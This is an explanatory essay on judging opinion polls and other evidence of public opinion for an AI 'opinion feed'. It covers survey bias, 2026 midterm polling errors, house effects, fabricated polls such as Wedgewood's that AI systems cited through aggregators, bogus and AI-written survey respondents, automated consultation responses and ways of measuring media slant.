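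In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, reply to an earlier draft of Bradley and colleagues' paper. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but object to judging it by that figure because they designed it to detect changes and compare places, which a steady bias needn't spoil. Bradley and colleagues had found that it ranked the states poorly in late March. Reinhart and Tibshirani answer that the states then had similar rates, which made them hard to rank, and that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By early May, when the states' rates differed more, the survey's ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's. Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that the formula doesn't account for people misreporting whether they were vaccinated, so what looks like selection bias may partly be false answers.

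Both sides have a good case, and later work by another group supports much of the reply. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands*, found that the American Facebook survey typically overestimated the vaccination rate by 12.8 points, but was off by only 0.7 points on the weekly change and about 3 points on the gap between men and women. In India, the error was 39 points on the rate and 0.3 on the weekly change.

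But small errors can add up. If the survey overstates every weekly change by 0.7 points, it will overstate the change over fourteen weeks by about ten points. This fits Bradley and colleagues' finding that the error in the Facebook survey grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. A curator could use such a survey to say that opinion moved this month, or that women are more in favour than men, but should not use it for the percentage in favour or for a trend over several years.

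Random recruitment doesn't always make a survey accurate. Yang and colleagues also checked a small Indian telephone survey that used a probability sample (one in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection), and its estimates were typically 16 points too high.

*Opt-in polls*, which people volunteer to take, usually online, have been more accurate in elections than the vaccine results might suggest. Strength In Numbers reports that Enns and three colleagues analyzed polls of the 2024 presidential race and found an average error of 3.3 points for probability polls and 4.1 for the others. But among the others, firms that had joined a professional transparency scheme or filed their data in a public archive had an average error of only 2.3 points. Enns's firm, Verasight, also conducts the polls for Strength In Numbers and has an obvious interest in this comparison.

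Even if the result is right, it may not apply to polls about values. Gelman says election polls are accurate because pollsters know what predicts a vote, above all the previous vote, and can adjust for it. They have no equally good predictor for most questions about values.

### The 2026 midterms

Elections are the most familiar test of polls, and polls did rather badly in the latest American one, the November 2026 midterms, which the Democrats won more easily than expected from the polls. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that the Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. These figures measure error in the margin between the parties, so a 3.5-point miss means each party's share was off by less than 2 points.

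Other accounts make the miss sound worse. Rothschild (2026) wrote *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* the day after the election, while Morris, with more votes counted, ranks the 2026 miss behind those of 2020, 1998 and 2016. Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, calls the miss the largest this century, but he looks only at the national House vote, where the polls had the Democrats about 9 points ahead and the result was heading for 14. The direction of the error was consistent, though. In Pew's first count, Democrats beat their polling averages by at least 2 points in 23 of 27 races for senator and governor (*Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins*, 2026).

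The pollsters disagree about the cause. An election poll has to estimate who will vote as well as what people think, and Morris mostly blames the models that pollsters use to predict turnout. For his main evidence, he took his own newsletter's polls, weighted all adults to match the 2024 result, which Trump won narrowly, and then looked only at those who said they would definitely vote in 2026. This group had favoured Kamala Harris by 5.2 points in 2024, and the people who actually voted in 2026 had favoured her by about 5. The group also preferred the Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the final result. This suggests that the right people were in the sample and that the error came from deciding which of them to count as voters.

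Morris concedes that this test would miss some kinds of nonresponse. For example, Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats might have been less willing to take surveys than loyal ones. But among the Trump voters in his final poll who were sure to vote, 9% backed the Democrats, compared with 7% in a large survey of people who voted, so his poll had, if anything, slightly too many switchers.

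Kellner, a former president of the polling company YouGov, thinks the polls were wrong about particular groups. Polls that published results by age had Democrats about 20 points ahead among voters under 30, whereas a New York Times analysis of 25,000 voters found a lead of 41. The polls also showed a Democratic lead of about 65 points among black voters, compared with 80 in the analysis. He suggests pollsters look at whom they recruit to their panels.

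These figures fit his explanation, but they would also fit Morris's. A poll with a perfect sample of young adults would still get young *voters* wrong if the pollster misjudged which of them would turn out. The simplest nonresponse theory, that Democrats were harder to reach, looks unlikely. Keeter (2026) reports in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take pre-election surveys. That would have made the raw samples too Democratic, but the published polls erred in the opposite direction.

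The dispute matters to a curator because, as Gelman points out, a survey about issues doesn't need to forecast who will vote. If Morris is right, most of the 2026 error would disappear from an opinion feed built from polls of all adults, which don't use turnout models. If instead the young people on the panels are unrepresentative, the panels will also give wrong results for young people's views on drugs or marriage. Morris has the better evidence so far, but it comes mainly from one pollster.

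This is another reason for a curator to avoid "likely voter" figures when the question is about the whole country. A fixed correction wouldn't work, because the partisan gap between likely voters and all adults changes direction. Strength In Numbers' *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms* (2026) found that likely voters had typically been more Republican than all adults over the previous five election cycles, but were more Democratic in 2026.

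### From votes to values

If polls can be off by several points on elections, they might be equally wrong about abortion or immigration. Pew Research Center tested this after the 2020 election, when many polls had overstated Biden's lead. *What 2020's Election Poll Errors Tell Us* weighted the answers to 48 issue questions from Pew's panel of more than 10,000 adults in two ways. The balanced version had Biden's correct lead of 4.4 points among voters and equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats among nonvoters. The tilted version had a Biden lead of 12 points among voters, the largest in any major national poll near the end of the campaign, and a 10-point Democratic advantage among nonvoters.

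The share giving a particular answer changed by less than 1 point on average, and by 3 points at most. One of the 3-point changes was in Trump's job approval, which fell from 39% in the balanced version to 36% in the tilted one. Views on the size of government and on the effects of immigration moved by 2 points.

The effect is small because a large change in a lead involves few people. In a poll of 1,000, replacing 38 Biden voters with 38 Trump voters cuts Biden's 12-point lead to about 4. The swap changes fewer than 38 answers to other questions, because each candidate's supporters disagree among themselves. Of Trump's supporters, 31% said newcomers from other countries strengthen American society, and 23% of Biden's wanted a smaller government. If 80% of Biden's voters and 30% of Trump's hold some view, the swap moves the overall result by 3.8% of that 50-point gap, or 1.9 points.

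This is reassuring, but it depends on the assumption, which Pew states openly, that the Trump and Biden voters who take its surveys hold the same views as those who don't. The simulation changes how many partisans of each kind there are, so it can't show what happens if those who respond have different views from those in the same party who don't. This is the same problem as with the graduates above.

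The assumption may not hold for some questions. Pew says that people who distrust other people or institutions may also be less willing to take surveys, in which case polls would overstate trust and anything related to it. Suppose 40% of the public thinks most people can be trusted, and 4% of them respond to a poll, compared with 2% of everyone else. The poll would then put the trusting share at 57%. If both parties contain the same mix of trusting and distrustful people, correcting the party balance would not change that figure.

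The evidence on civic engagement is firmer. Pew says it knows that polls include too many people who follow politics, volunteer and help others. It weights for this, but the weighting may not solve the problem. Gelman cites reports that socially isolated voters were less likely to take part in surveys and more likely to support Trump. *Measuring and incorporating resentment origins of non-response bias in polling data* (2026), a preprint, proposes that some people are generally unreceptive to polls and that low census response could show where they live. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, pollsters could weight on data that does not come from the people who answer polls.

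The likely size of the error therefore depends a lot on the subject. Nonresponse probably shifts the results of a poll on tax or gun laws by no more than a few points. For polls on trust, loneliness, volunteering or interest in politics, a curator should expect larger errors and look for a survey with a much higher response rate, preferably a government one.

### What the pollster asked

Question wording can easily affect a poll's result more than a sample error as large as those seen in election polls. In July, the American polling firm Cygnal (2026) asked voters about the principle of requiring proof of citizenship to vote and about the SAVE Act, a Trump-backed bill that would make this law, with passports and birth certificates among the accepted documents. Support for the bill was 11 points lower than support for the principle.

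That can happen without anyone changing their views. Of those who supported the principle, 79% also supported the bill. Cygnal thinks the rest were mostly Democrats who turned against a measure associated with Trump, and that the paperwork put off few people in the middle. This explanation may be right, and the strong support among swing voters (a net 61 points in favour) is evidence for it. But the bill question differed from the principle question in at least two ways, the political label and the documents, so the 11-point gap alone can't show how much each contributed. A pollster could separate the two effects by showing random halves of the sample the same list of documents and mentioning Trump to only one half.

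The figures for the principle and for the bill both belong in the feed, each with its exact question. The gap between them is also worth reporting, because it would show a user who asks whether Americans support proof of citizenship that some stop supporting it when they hear whose bill it is.

The answer options and whatever comes just before the question also affect responses. For example, a series of questions about fraud could put people in a different mood from a series about long queues at polling stations.

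### House effects and averages

A *house effect* is a pollster's tendency to get higher figures for one side than other pollsters do, even when they ask about the same thing at the same time. It can come from how the firm recruits respondents, weights them, words its questions or treats the undecided, and it need not reflect the sponsor's politics. Gelman gives the example of Fox News, a conservative channel whose polls overestimated Biden's support in 2020.

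House effects can create false trends. Suppose three firms measure support for a policy in the same week and get 56%, 52% and 51%. The average is 53%, so the first firm is 3 points above it. The next month only that firm publishes a poll, and it shows 55%. A model that compared 55% with last month's average would report a rise of 2 points. Subtracting the firm's house effect gives 52%, a fall of 1 point, which is also what the firm's own two polls show. (In practice one would estimate the house effect from many polls, since a single difference of 3 points could be chance.)

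The adjustment only makes a firm comparable with its rivals. If all three are 4 points too high, the adjusted figure will be too. A house effect can also make a firm look accurate when it offsets an industry-wide error in the opposite direction. In 2024, Republican-affiliated pollsters were slightly more accurate than others, according to the *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). AAPOR suggests that this may be because they tend to release figures that favour Republicans in most elections. That tendency reduces a pollster's error when the average poll is too Democratic, but it would have increased the error in 2026, when the average poll was too Republican.

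A ranking of pollsters from one election is weak evidence of which are most accurate. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five firms' final polls in the closest Senate races of 2026 and found average errors ranging from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. The difference is large, but each firm had polled only four to six of the races, and not all the same ones. A record over several elections, including some where the polls erred in each direction, is a much better guide.

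*Poll aggregators*, sites that collect many pollsters' results and often average them, reduce the errors that differ from poll to poll. They can't reduce an error that all the polls share. If *k* similar polls have independent errors with a standard deviation of *s*, and a shared error with a standard deviation of *b*, the typical error of their average is

√(*b*² + *s*²/*k*)

With *s* at 2 points and *b* at 1.5, a single poll has a typical error of 2.5 points, and an average of twenty polls has a typical error of 1.57. An average of a thousand would still have an error of about 1.5. In the midterms, for example, Kellner's 5-point error in the House vote was for an average of more than twenty polls.

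Pooling polls by number of respondents is a worse way to combine them, because the largest poll dominates the result however bad it is. Pooling the Facebook and Axios-Ipsos surveys this way would have given an error of 16.9 points, barely below Facebook's 17, while Axios-Ipsos alone was off by 4.2. Meng advises giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests.

Election forecasters can base such weights on past results. FiftyPlusOne, an aggregator and forecaster, weights polls, past voting patterns and experts' race ratings by how accurate each has been in earlier elections. No election result can check a poll about values, so a curator has to judge its quality mostly from its methods, with the firm's record in elections as supporting evidence.

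For an opinion feed, averaging polls would be reasonable only if they asked nearly the same question of the same population within a few weeks of each other. Averaging Ipsos's question on legalising assisted dying with Whitestone's on pausing the bill would produce a number that measures support for neither. When the wording differs, it is better to list each result with its question. The curator should also record which polls went into each average. Otherwise the model may retrieve a poll, an aggregator's average that includes it and three news stories about it, and treat them as five separate pieces of evidence.

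### A checklist for admitting a poll

These checks assume that real people answered the questions, which can no longer be taken for granted in online polls. They also assume that the target population is all adults in a country.

1. **Who could take part?** Admit polls of all adults as evidence about the country. Label polls of registered or likely voters as such, and note age limits and missing regions or languages.
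2. **How did the pollster find them?** For random recruitment, get the cumulative response rate and not just the rate for the final survey. For an opt-in poll, require a published method and a good record. Without those, use it for short-term changes and differences between groups at most.
3. **What did the pollster weight by?** In the United States, age, sex, race, education and past vote or party are a sensible minimum. On trust or civic life, look for an adjustment for engagement too. If the firm publishes results under more than one weighting, store the range.
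4. **What exactly was the question?** Require the full wording, every answer option and the share who chose "don't know". If they are unavailable, leave the poll out, since there is no way to tell what the percentage measures.
5. **Who paid for the poll, and who decided to release it?** A campaign can commission several polls and publish the best one. Its polls may still be sound, but they need a label and, if possible, an independent poll on the same subject.
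6. **How accurate has the firm been?** Look at several elections and at the direction of its errors. For a new firm, compare its results on standard questions with those of a high-quality government survey.
7. **How large is the real uncertainty?** Gelman reports that the other errors in public election polls are on average about as large as sampling error. Two independent errors of equal size combine to √2 times either one, so a published margin of ±3 should be about ±4.2. Do the same for subgroups, whose margins are much wider to begin with.
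8. **Would a plausible bias change the conclusion?** Divide the share in favour by the share not in favour. If the ratio is below about 1.2, as it is for any majority smaller than 54.5%, have the model describe opinion as closely divided.

The first and fourth checks should be strict, because a poll of the wrong people or with an unknown question can't answer what the user asked. The other six are better used to decide how much weight to give a poll. In countries with few pollsters, a curator who insisted on all eight might have no polls left, leaving the feed with only news and public statements as evidence of public opinion. An imperfect poll with its faults labeled is usually better than no poll.

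## Fake polls, fake respondents and unrepresentative public comments

Every check on that list depends on someone having answered the pollster's questions. In 2026 at least two American organizations published polls without interviewing anyone, and one organization's numbers appeared in the *New York Times* and in hundreds of answers from AI systems.

### Wedgewood Polls

Wedgewood Polls first appeared in June 2026 with a poll of Louisiana's Senate primary, and published results for some of the year's closest races over the summer and autumn. On 20 October it admitted on X that it had made up nearly all of them. According to *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026), the firm called this an "experimental project" to see how easily an invented pollster could gain traction, and said it had been "far too easy". It claimed that one poll, in Nebraska, was real. A data scientist at a rival aggregator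 had donated his own money towards that poll to encourage young pollsters.

*How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* cited about 15 Wedgewood polls between June and October, and that Newsweek, MS NOW and Politico also used them. Mallory McMorrow, who dropped out of a Democratic primary in Michigan, says her fundraising "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll in late June showed her in single digits.

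At least two organisations had scrutinised Wedgewood, although it blamed a lack of scrutiny. It answered questions from the *Times* about who its pollsters were, how they drew their sample, contacted people and weighted the results, and who was paying. The aggregator FiftyPlusOne asked similar questions and got two names. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) say in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that they confirmed one of the two had worked in polling and went through the firm's methodology statement in detail. Nothing looked odd, because pollsters do leave firms and set up on their own.

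A dishonest pollster who knows the industry can answer all of those questions. Wedgewood was caught because of its data. On 15 October it sent FiftyPlusOne its raw data, meaning the individual answers behind the percentages, and five days later FiftyPlusOne asked it to comment on an investigation into its work. Wedgewood confessed publicly instead of replying.

### How the numbers reached AI systems

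An American group called Innovating for the Public Good was already monitoring what AI systems told voters about the midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by the group's founder (Gardner, 2026), describes the research, which the group commissioned from Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group. The researchers chose 63 races for the House, the Senate and governorships that two well-known forecasters rated as close in July, and collected the questions that Google's autocomplete most often suggests about them. They put those questions word for word to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two versions of Google search. Some questions tested attack lines aimed at Democratic candidates, which suggests that the group sympathises with Democrats, but that hardly matters for counting how often a pollster's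 name turns up.

Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of the 151,872 answers collected by 20 October quoted a Wedgewood poll as a data point. Those 869 answers covered 15 of the 63 races and appeared on 83 of the 85 days of collection. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented Wedgewood's poll as the latest, and none of the answers the group reviewed questioned the pollster.

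None of the citations in the collection led to Wedgewood's own website. The numbers came through poll aggregators. Of the 869 answers, 481 cited 270toWin, 465 cited Pollsmax and 261 cited RealClearPolling. FiftyPlusOne, which later exposed the fraud, appeared in 97 answers.

A careful user who clicked on one of those citations would have found a real page on a site with a decent reputation, and the figure in its table would have matched the one in the answer. Checking a citation shows whether the model copied its source correctly, and here it generally had. An automated checker that compares each sentence of an answer with the cited page would have passed these answers for the same reason. The falsehood entered two steps earlier, when Wedgewood typed out a result and an aggregator accepted it. Even a more suspicious user who went to the firm's own site would have found a methodology statement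 there.

Checking a second source could easily have made the fake poll look more credible, because a user might have seen two or three seemingly independent sites agree on a number that one person had invented. The group lists eight aggregators, and 797 of the 869 answers cited at least one of them. Those 797 answers contained 1,854 citations to the eight, an average of 2.3 each. Not every cited table necessarily included the fake poll, but many probably did, since the same polls were in circulation.

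Wedgewood appeared in only about 0.6% of all answers. That understates the problem somewhat, since many questions were about candidates' backgrounds or voting rules and didn't call for a poll. Copilot repeated the fake figures in 298 answers, ChatGPT in 258, Claude in 147 and Gemini in 13. If each system gave roughly a seventh of the answers, the fake figures appeared in 1.4% of Copilot's answers and 0.06% of Gemini's. Nobody has explained the gap, but Gemini may have had better sources or may quote fewer polls.

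The data end on the day of the confession, so they can't show how quickly the systems dropped the numbers after the aggregators deleted them.

### Median Strategies and older fakes

Two months earlier, the firm Median Strategies had posted at least three invented polls from three states. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, cited one as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum", according to PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (2026). Within days the firm admitted the fraud to the Los Angeles Times and called it a social experiment, as Wedgewood later would. AAPOR (2026), the pollsters' professional association, says at least one news outlet and some aggregators had passed the numbers on. But the best-known aggregators mostly left them out because Median hadn't supplied the basic information they require.

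Checking a poll's documentation catches only forgers who don't bother to fake it, and faking it has never been hard. The firm Research 2000 issued each of its invented polls with a methodology section and a sample questionnaire, according to a University of Michigan blog. Strength In Numbers (2026) reports that the firm faked a daily tracking poll of President Obama's approval for more than a year before anyone caught it, and that AI tools now make it trivial to produce the release documents and even the detailed tables.

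It is unclear why anyone fabricates polls. In *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media*, the pollster Roth Smith (2026) reports a widespread suspicion that both firms were trying to move prediction markets and profit from it, but no one has published proof. Roth Smith also argues that journalists and social media give surprising results far more attention than dull ones, a point that is better supported and matters more to a curator. A search engine that ranks pages partly by attention would therefore tend to place invented polls above honest ones.

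A fake poll does the most damage where real polls are scarce. If it is one of *k* polls in an average and its result is *d* points away from the others, it moves the average by *d*/*k*. A fake that is 10 points off therefore shifts an average of twenty polls by half a point and an average of two by five points. Close Senate races attract dozens of polls, but most questions about values attract only one or two a year.

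Partial fabrication is even harder to spot. FiftyPlusOne permanently banned another firm, The Public Sentiment Institute, after it admitted making up selected respondents' vote choices. The interviews were real, and so was the rest of the data, including ages and postcodes.

### Real polls with fake respondents

An honest pollster can also publish invented opinions if respondents make up their answers. Online panels give people a small reward for each survey, and some click through as many as they can without reading the questions. Pollsters call them *bogus respondents*. They are mainly a problem for opt-in polls, because people can't sign themselves up for a poll that draws its respondents at random from a list.

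Pollsters usually deal with bogus respondents by screening them out. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, tested three ways of doing this using an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults from November 2024.

One check was a set of four trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up, 9% said they received payments from a railway agency abolished in 1920, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Answering yes to any of the four questions marked a respondent as bogus.

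The second method was a commercial prescreening service, which asks a few questions before the survey starts and checks the person's device and location. It normally turns away people who fail, but Pew let them take the survey so it could compare the results with and without them. The last method was to ask for a name and address and discard anyone the researchers couldn't find in a commercial database of voters.

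No one knows which respondents were bogus, so Mercer looked for signs in their answers. Honest people should rarely answer "yes" to ten or more of fifteen mostly unrelated questions. Their written answers should be relevant to the question, and their choices shouldn't depend on the order of the options.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 1,963 (18%) | 5,369 (48%) | 7,137 (64%) |
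| "Yes" to ten or more questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Irrelevant or nonsensical written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Presidential vote, 2024 | tie | Harris +3 | Harris +6 | Harris +7 |

Matching respondents to the voter file made the sample worse. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and those who refused were better respondents. Of those who refused, 3% said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Privacy-minded people apparently also read questions more carefully. Many bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone other than themselves.

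Trap questions and prescreening did about equally well, though each had an advantage on one measure. Trap questions are yes-or-no questions, so they are bound to remove people who say "yes" to everything. The prescreening service includes a written question, so it catches people who write nonsense. The fairest comparison is the effect of answer order, where the two methods did nearly the same. But prescreening removed almost three times as many people, which suggests that many of them were usable respondents. Mercer says there is no direct way to know whether they were.

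Neither method fully solved the problem. Before screening, 43% of respondents said undocumented immigrants should have no legal way to stay when that option was listed first, compared with 34% when it was listed second. After screening with trap questions, the gap fell from 9 points to 4.

How much this matters depends on how common the opinion is. Let *b* be the share of bogus respondents, *a* the share of them who say "yes", and *p* the true share among everyone else. The poll will show

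observed = (1 − *b*) × *p* + *b* × *a*

If 7% of a poll's respondents are bogus and always say "yes", a view that 60% of the public holds will appear to have 62.8% support, which is a tolerable error, but a view that 2% hold will appear to have 8.9%. Anyone building an opinion feed should therefore be very wary of opt-in polls in which a small minority holds an alarming view, such as one in ten people approving of political violence. They should be warier still when the minority is supposedly young or Hispanic, because bogus respondents disproportionately claim to belong to these groups, perhaps to qualify for more surveys. In Pew's unscreened sample, 13% of self-described Hispanic respondents gave ten or more "yes" answers.

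In the bottom row of the table, the unscreened sample shows a tie in an election that Trump narrowly won, and every method of cleaning moved the estimate further from the actual result. Genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, while bogus ones mostly claimed to have voted for Trump, so the two errors offset each other. Mercer thinks bogus respondents tend to name whoever won, because in an earlier Pew study of the 2020 election they claimed by wide margins to have backed Biden. If pollsters are judged by election results, a panel with many bogus respondents can therefore look accurate, and a pollster who removes them can appear to get worse.

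### Answers written by AI

Pew used a GPT model to sort most of the written answers in its test, and classed only 1% of the answers as probably AI-written. Those answers had an easily recognisable style, so Pew may have missed subtler ones. The survey is also now two years old.

The political scientist Sean Westwood warned in 2025 that AI systems could fill in online surveys well enough to pass the usual checks. The signs Pew used to identify bogus respondents all come from carelessness, which a model can avoid. A model answering as a retired teacher from Ohio, for example, will deny having been to the Space Station, write a relevant paragraph about her pension, and choose answers without being swayed by their order.

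The best evidence suggests that AI help is rare in surveys. A study from October 2026 used chat histories that people had donated to researchers and found AI help in about 1% of 712,930 survey submissions. If 1% of a poll's responses involved AI, they would move the result by no more than 1 percentage point, even if they all gave the same answer.

The two findings are compatible, because Westwood described what is possible and the later study measured what people who volunteered their chat logs had done. Someone running two hundred fake panellists from a laptop has good reason not to share their logs, and may use software that leaves no chat history. The 1% is a fair estimate of chatbot use by ordinary respondents, but it is weak evidence about organised fraud.

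Organised fraud would also need far fewer answers to do harm, because a campaign or a foreign government would make its fake answers favour one side, whereas reward hunters don't care which side wins. If a poll of 1,000 people split 520 to 480 in favour of a policy, adding 41 fake opponents would produce a majority against it.

Some firms openly ask AI systems what people would think instead of asking people, as Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* notes. This may be useful in market research, but the results don't belong in an opinion feed. They would return a model's own estimates of public opinion to it, with a sample size, as if people had been surveyed. Curators should exclude such polls by rule, since a news story about one may mention the method only in its last paragraph, if at all.

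### Public comments

Some government consultation responses, petition signatures and social media posts don't come from real people. These sources can still seem like an inexpensive substitute for polls because they are plentiful, recent and appear to be in people's own words.

A British government consultation on vaping received 118,756 responses. An analysis in the journal *Tobacco Control* judged 76% of them to be automated, which leaves about 28,500. The raw total is therefore almost useless for measuring the views of the people who took part. If, for illustration, 60% of the genuine respondents favoured some restriction, the total would show 14% in favour if all the automated responses opposed it (0.24 × 60%) and 90% if they all supported it. Conversely, a total of 20% in favour could mean that anywhere from 0% to 83% of the genuine respondents were in favour.

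A headline about "nearly 120,000 responses" would give a model that retrieved it none of this information. The number would, if anything, make the finding look stronger than one from a poll of a thousand people.

Separating automated responses from those sent by real people also takes judgement. Campaign groups often give their supporters a suggested text, and thousands of people submit it unchanged. These responses look automated, but each expresses a real person's opinion. A filter can exclude these people if it is too strict or admit automated responses if it is too lenient, so a curator who stores consultation results should record the totals before and after filtering, along with the filtering rule.

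Even a perfect filter would leave the views of 28,500 people who chose to respond to a consultation about vaping. Vapers, shopkeepers and doctors are probably overrepresented among them, and people with no strong feelings are probably nearly absent. This is a more extreme form of nonresponse, because there is no list of invited people to compare the respondents against and usually too little information about them to weight the results.

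Social media has the same defect, and one person can also post a thousand times. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets about national politics, and that people over 50 wrote most of them. Twitter has since become X and its users are different, so the exact figures will have changed, but such lopsidedness is typical of online platforms and probably persists on X.

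Unequal posting shrinks the effective sample, even if the heavy posters are typical. When each person's opinion is weighted by their share *w* of the posts, the collection is about as informative as 1/Σ*w*² equally weighted people. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 users write 97% of the posts, and everyone within each group posts equally often, the effective sample is about 1,060 people. Counting each author once fixes this.

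The other harm is bias, which counting authors instead of posts only partly corrects. Suppose 70% of heavy posters oppose a policy, along with 50% of light posters and 40% of people who never post about politics. Counting posts might give 69% opposition, while counting authors gives 52%. If most people never post, opposition among the public is closer to 40%, but there is no way to learn that from the posts.

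Social media supplied 6% of all citations in the midterm monitoring, according to Gardner, so posts do reach AI systems. But in October the systems cited social media so much less that campaign websites drew about two and a half times as many citations as all the social platforms combined. A curator who relies on a search company to include or exclude posts should expect the policy to change without notice.

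Public comments are still good evidence of what the arguments are, how the people most affected describe their situation, and who has organised. Bourdieu called this mobilised opinion, and a feed can include it under that label, but the model should never use it to estimate what percentage of the public holds a view.

### What a curator can check

The most useful step is to ask any unfamiliar pollster for its raw data, and to refuse the poll if the firm declines. The curator can then recompute the published percentages and look for repeated rows or impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with a doctorate and four grandchildren. FiftyPlusOne's staff discuss this use of raw data in Morris (2026), in *How FiftyPlusOne busted a fake pollster*, where they also mention that a second firm they were investigating, SoCal Strategies, deleted its entire internet history. (A deletion proves nothing,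 but it is a good reason to keep copies.)

Where a firm has published many polls, its headline figures can also be checked for too little variation. If ten polls of 600 people each are taken while opinion is steady, their results should vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the standard deviation is only 0.7, the odds against so little variation arising by chance are more than a thousand to one. People who invent numbers tend to vary them too little. Weighting by past vote can also make honest results unusually steady, so a curator should treat low variation as a reason to ask questions. Neither test will catch a forger who simulates respondents with realistic noise, or one who alters a single column of a real survey.

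A second check is to find out which company supplied the respondents and ask it whether it ran the survey, when, and with how many people. This should expose a pollster that interviewed nobody, and it doesn't rely on the suspected pollster's word. It fails when the pollster does its own fieldwork. It also can't detect altered answers or bogus respondents, because the supplier would truthfully confirm that 1,000 accounts completed the questionnaire.

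A long track record offers some protection, since few fraudsters want to wait six years. But accuracy alone is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because a forger can outperform most real pollsters by copying the average of everyone else's polls, which is usually closer to the truth than a single honest poll. Requiring a track record also excludes honest newcomers, which is why FiftyPlusOne was willing to give Wedgewood a chance.

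Searching for duplicates works well against crude automation in consultations and comment threads, but it doesn't catch an AI system told to write each comment differently. In Pew's test, shared internet addresses accounted for only a tenth of the survey cases that failed prescreening, and some of those may have come from families or students in the same building.

Timing helps in the same limited way. Ten thousand evenly spaced responses in one night are almost certainly automated, and a surprising poll from an unknown firm is worth checking if it appears just after heavy betting on the same race. But a genuine campaign email also produces a burst of responses, and a script can spread its responses over weeks. Mercer notes that looking for people who finish a survey too quickly misses most bogus respondents.

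Since a well-made fake could pass all five checks, a curator also needs a way to remove a poll after admitting it. The curator can keep polls from new firms in a separate part of the index and let the model retrieve them only with a label saying that nobody has verified them. Each poll should carry an identifier that also appears on every average and news story derived from it. Decision Desk HQ had to take 17 Wedgewood polls out of its averages. An opinion feed in the same position would have to find the polls, the old averages that included them, and every article that quoted either.

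## Choosing news outlets: slant and concentration

Polls about values are rare, so much of the time an opinion feed consists mainly of news. News is weak evidence of opinion because newsrooms pick events and speakers for being new, important or surprising, rarely for being typical. For example, they cover a protest of 300 people but not the 300,000 people in the same city who stayed home.

A model may mistake how often the news covers a view for how many people hold it. Suppose 80% of a country supports a policy, and its newspapers publish 100 stories about it, each quoting one supporter and one opponent. A model that counts voices will conclude that the country is evenly split, because the journalists quoted both sides equally. If the opponents also get extra coverage by staging a stunt every week, the model may conclude that they are the majority, even if nobody has changed their mind.

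News agencies such as the Associated Press add to concentration by selling the same story to many outlets, so forty pages can all reflect one reporter's choice of whom to quote. A curator should group these copies and count each group once.

The percentages in an answer should therefore come from polls. The choice of outlets still matters a great deal because it determines which events, arguments and speakers the model can find.

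### Three ways to measure slant

One way to measure an outlet's slant is by who reads or shares it. Yang used scores based on more than 1.5 million American Twitter accounts, which other researchers had matched to voter registration records. The scores run from −1 for outlets shared mostly by Democrats to +1 for those shared mostly by Republicans, and Yang counted anything below −0.33 as left-leaning and anything above 0.33 as right-leaning. Nobody has to judge the articles, so the method can cover many sites, over 129,000 in this case. The method assumes that people mostly share what they agree with, that Twitter users resemble other readers, and that American party affiliation is a sensible way to measure the slant of every outlet.

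That last assumption fails for foreign outlets. The scores class the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC as left-leaning, presumably because the Americans who share them are mostly Democrats. The scores don't measure where either site stands in Chinese or Russian politics. They also class the Guardian as centre, though most British readers would not.

Another approach scores the language of the articles. An outlet that writes "death tax" where others write "estate tax" reveals its slant. Newer methods have language models judge tone, which *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) defines as a story's emotional undertone, spin or evaluative posture. Because this approach works on single articles, it can detect changes over time. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) had three models score BBC and Guardian coverage of the wars in Gaza and Ukraine,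 and found that the two outlets' leanings often moved in parallel after major events.

The language approach assumes that slant shows in the wording and that the scorer is neutral. It can't detect the stories an outlet chose not to run. The study of the two wars also had no human ratings to check the models against, so it is hard to tell whether the outlets changed their attitude or had different events to describe.

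Expert ratings are the third option, and audits of AI systems often use ratings from the American site Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), MBFC scores run from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), with 35% of the weight on economic policy, 35% on social values, 15% on balance in straight news and 15% on editorial bias. An outlet with perfectly balanced straight news that scores −6 on the other three measures therefore gets 0.85 × −6 = −5.1. If a feed retrieves only that outlet's news reports, the rating overstates their slant.

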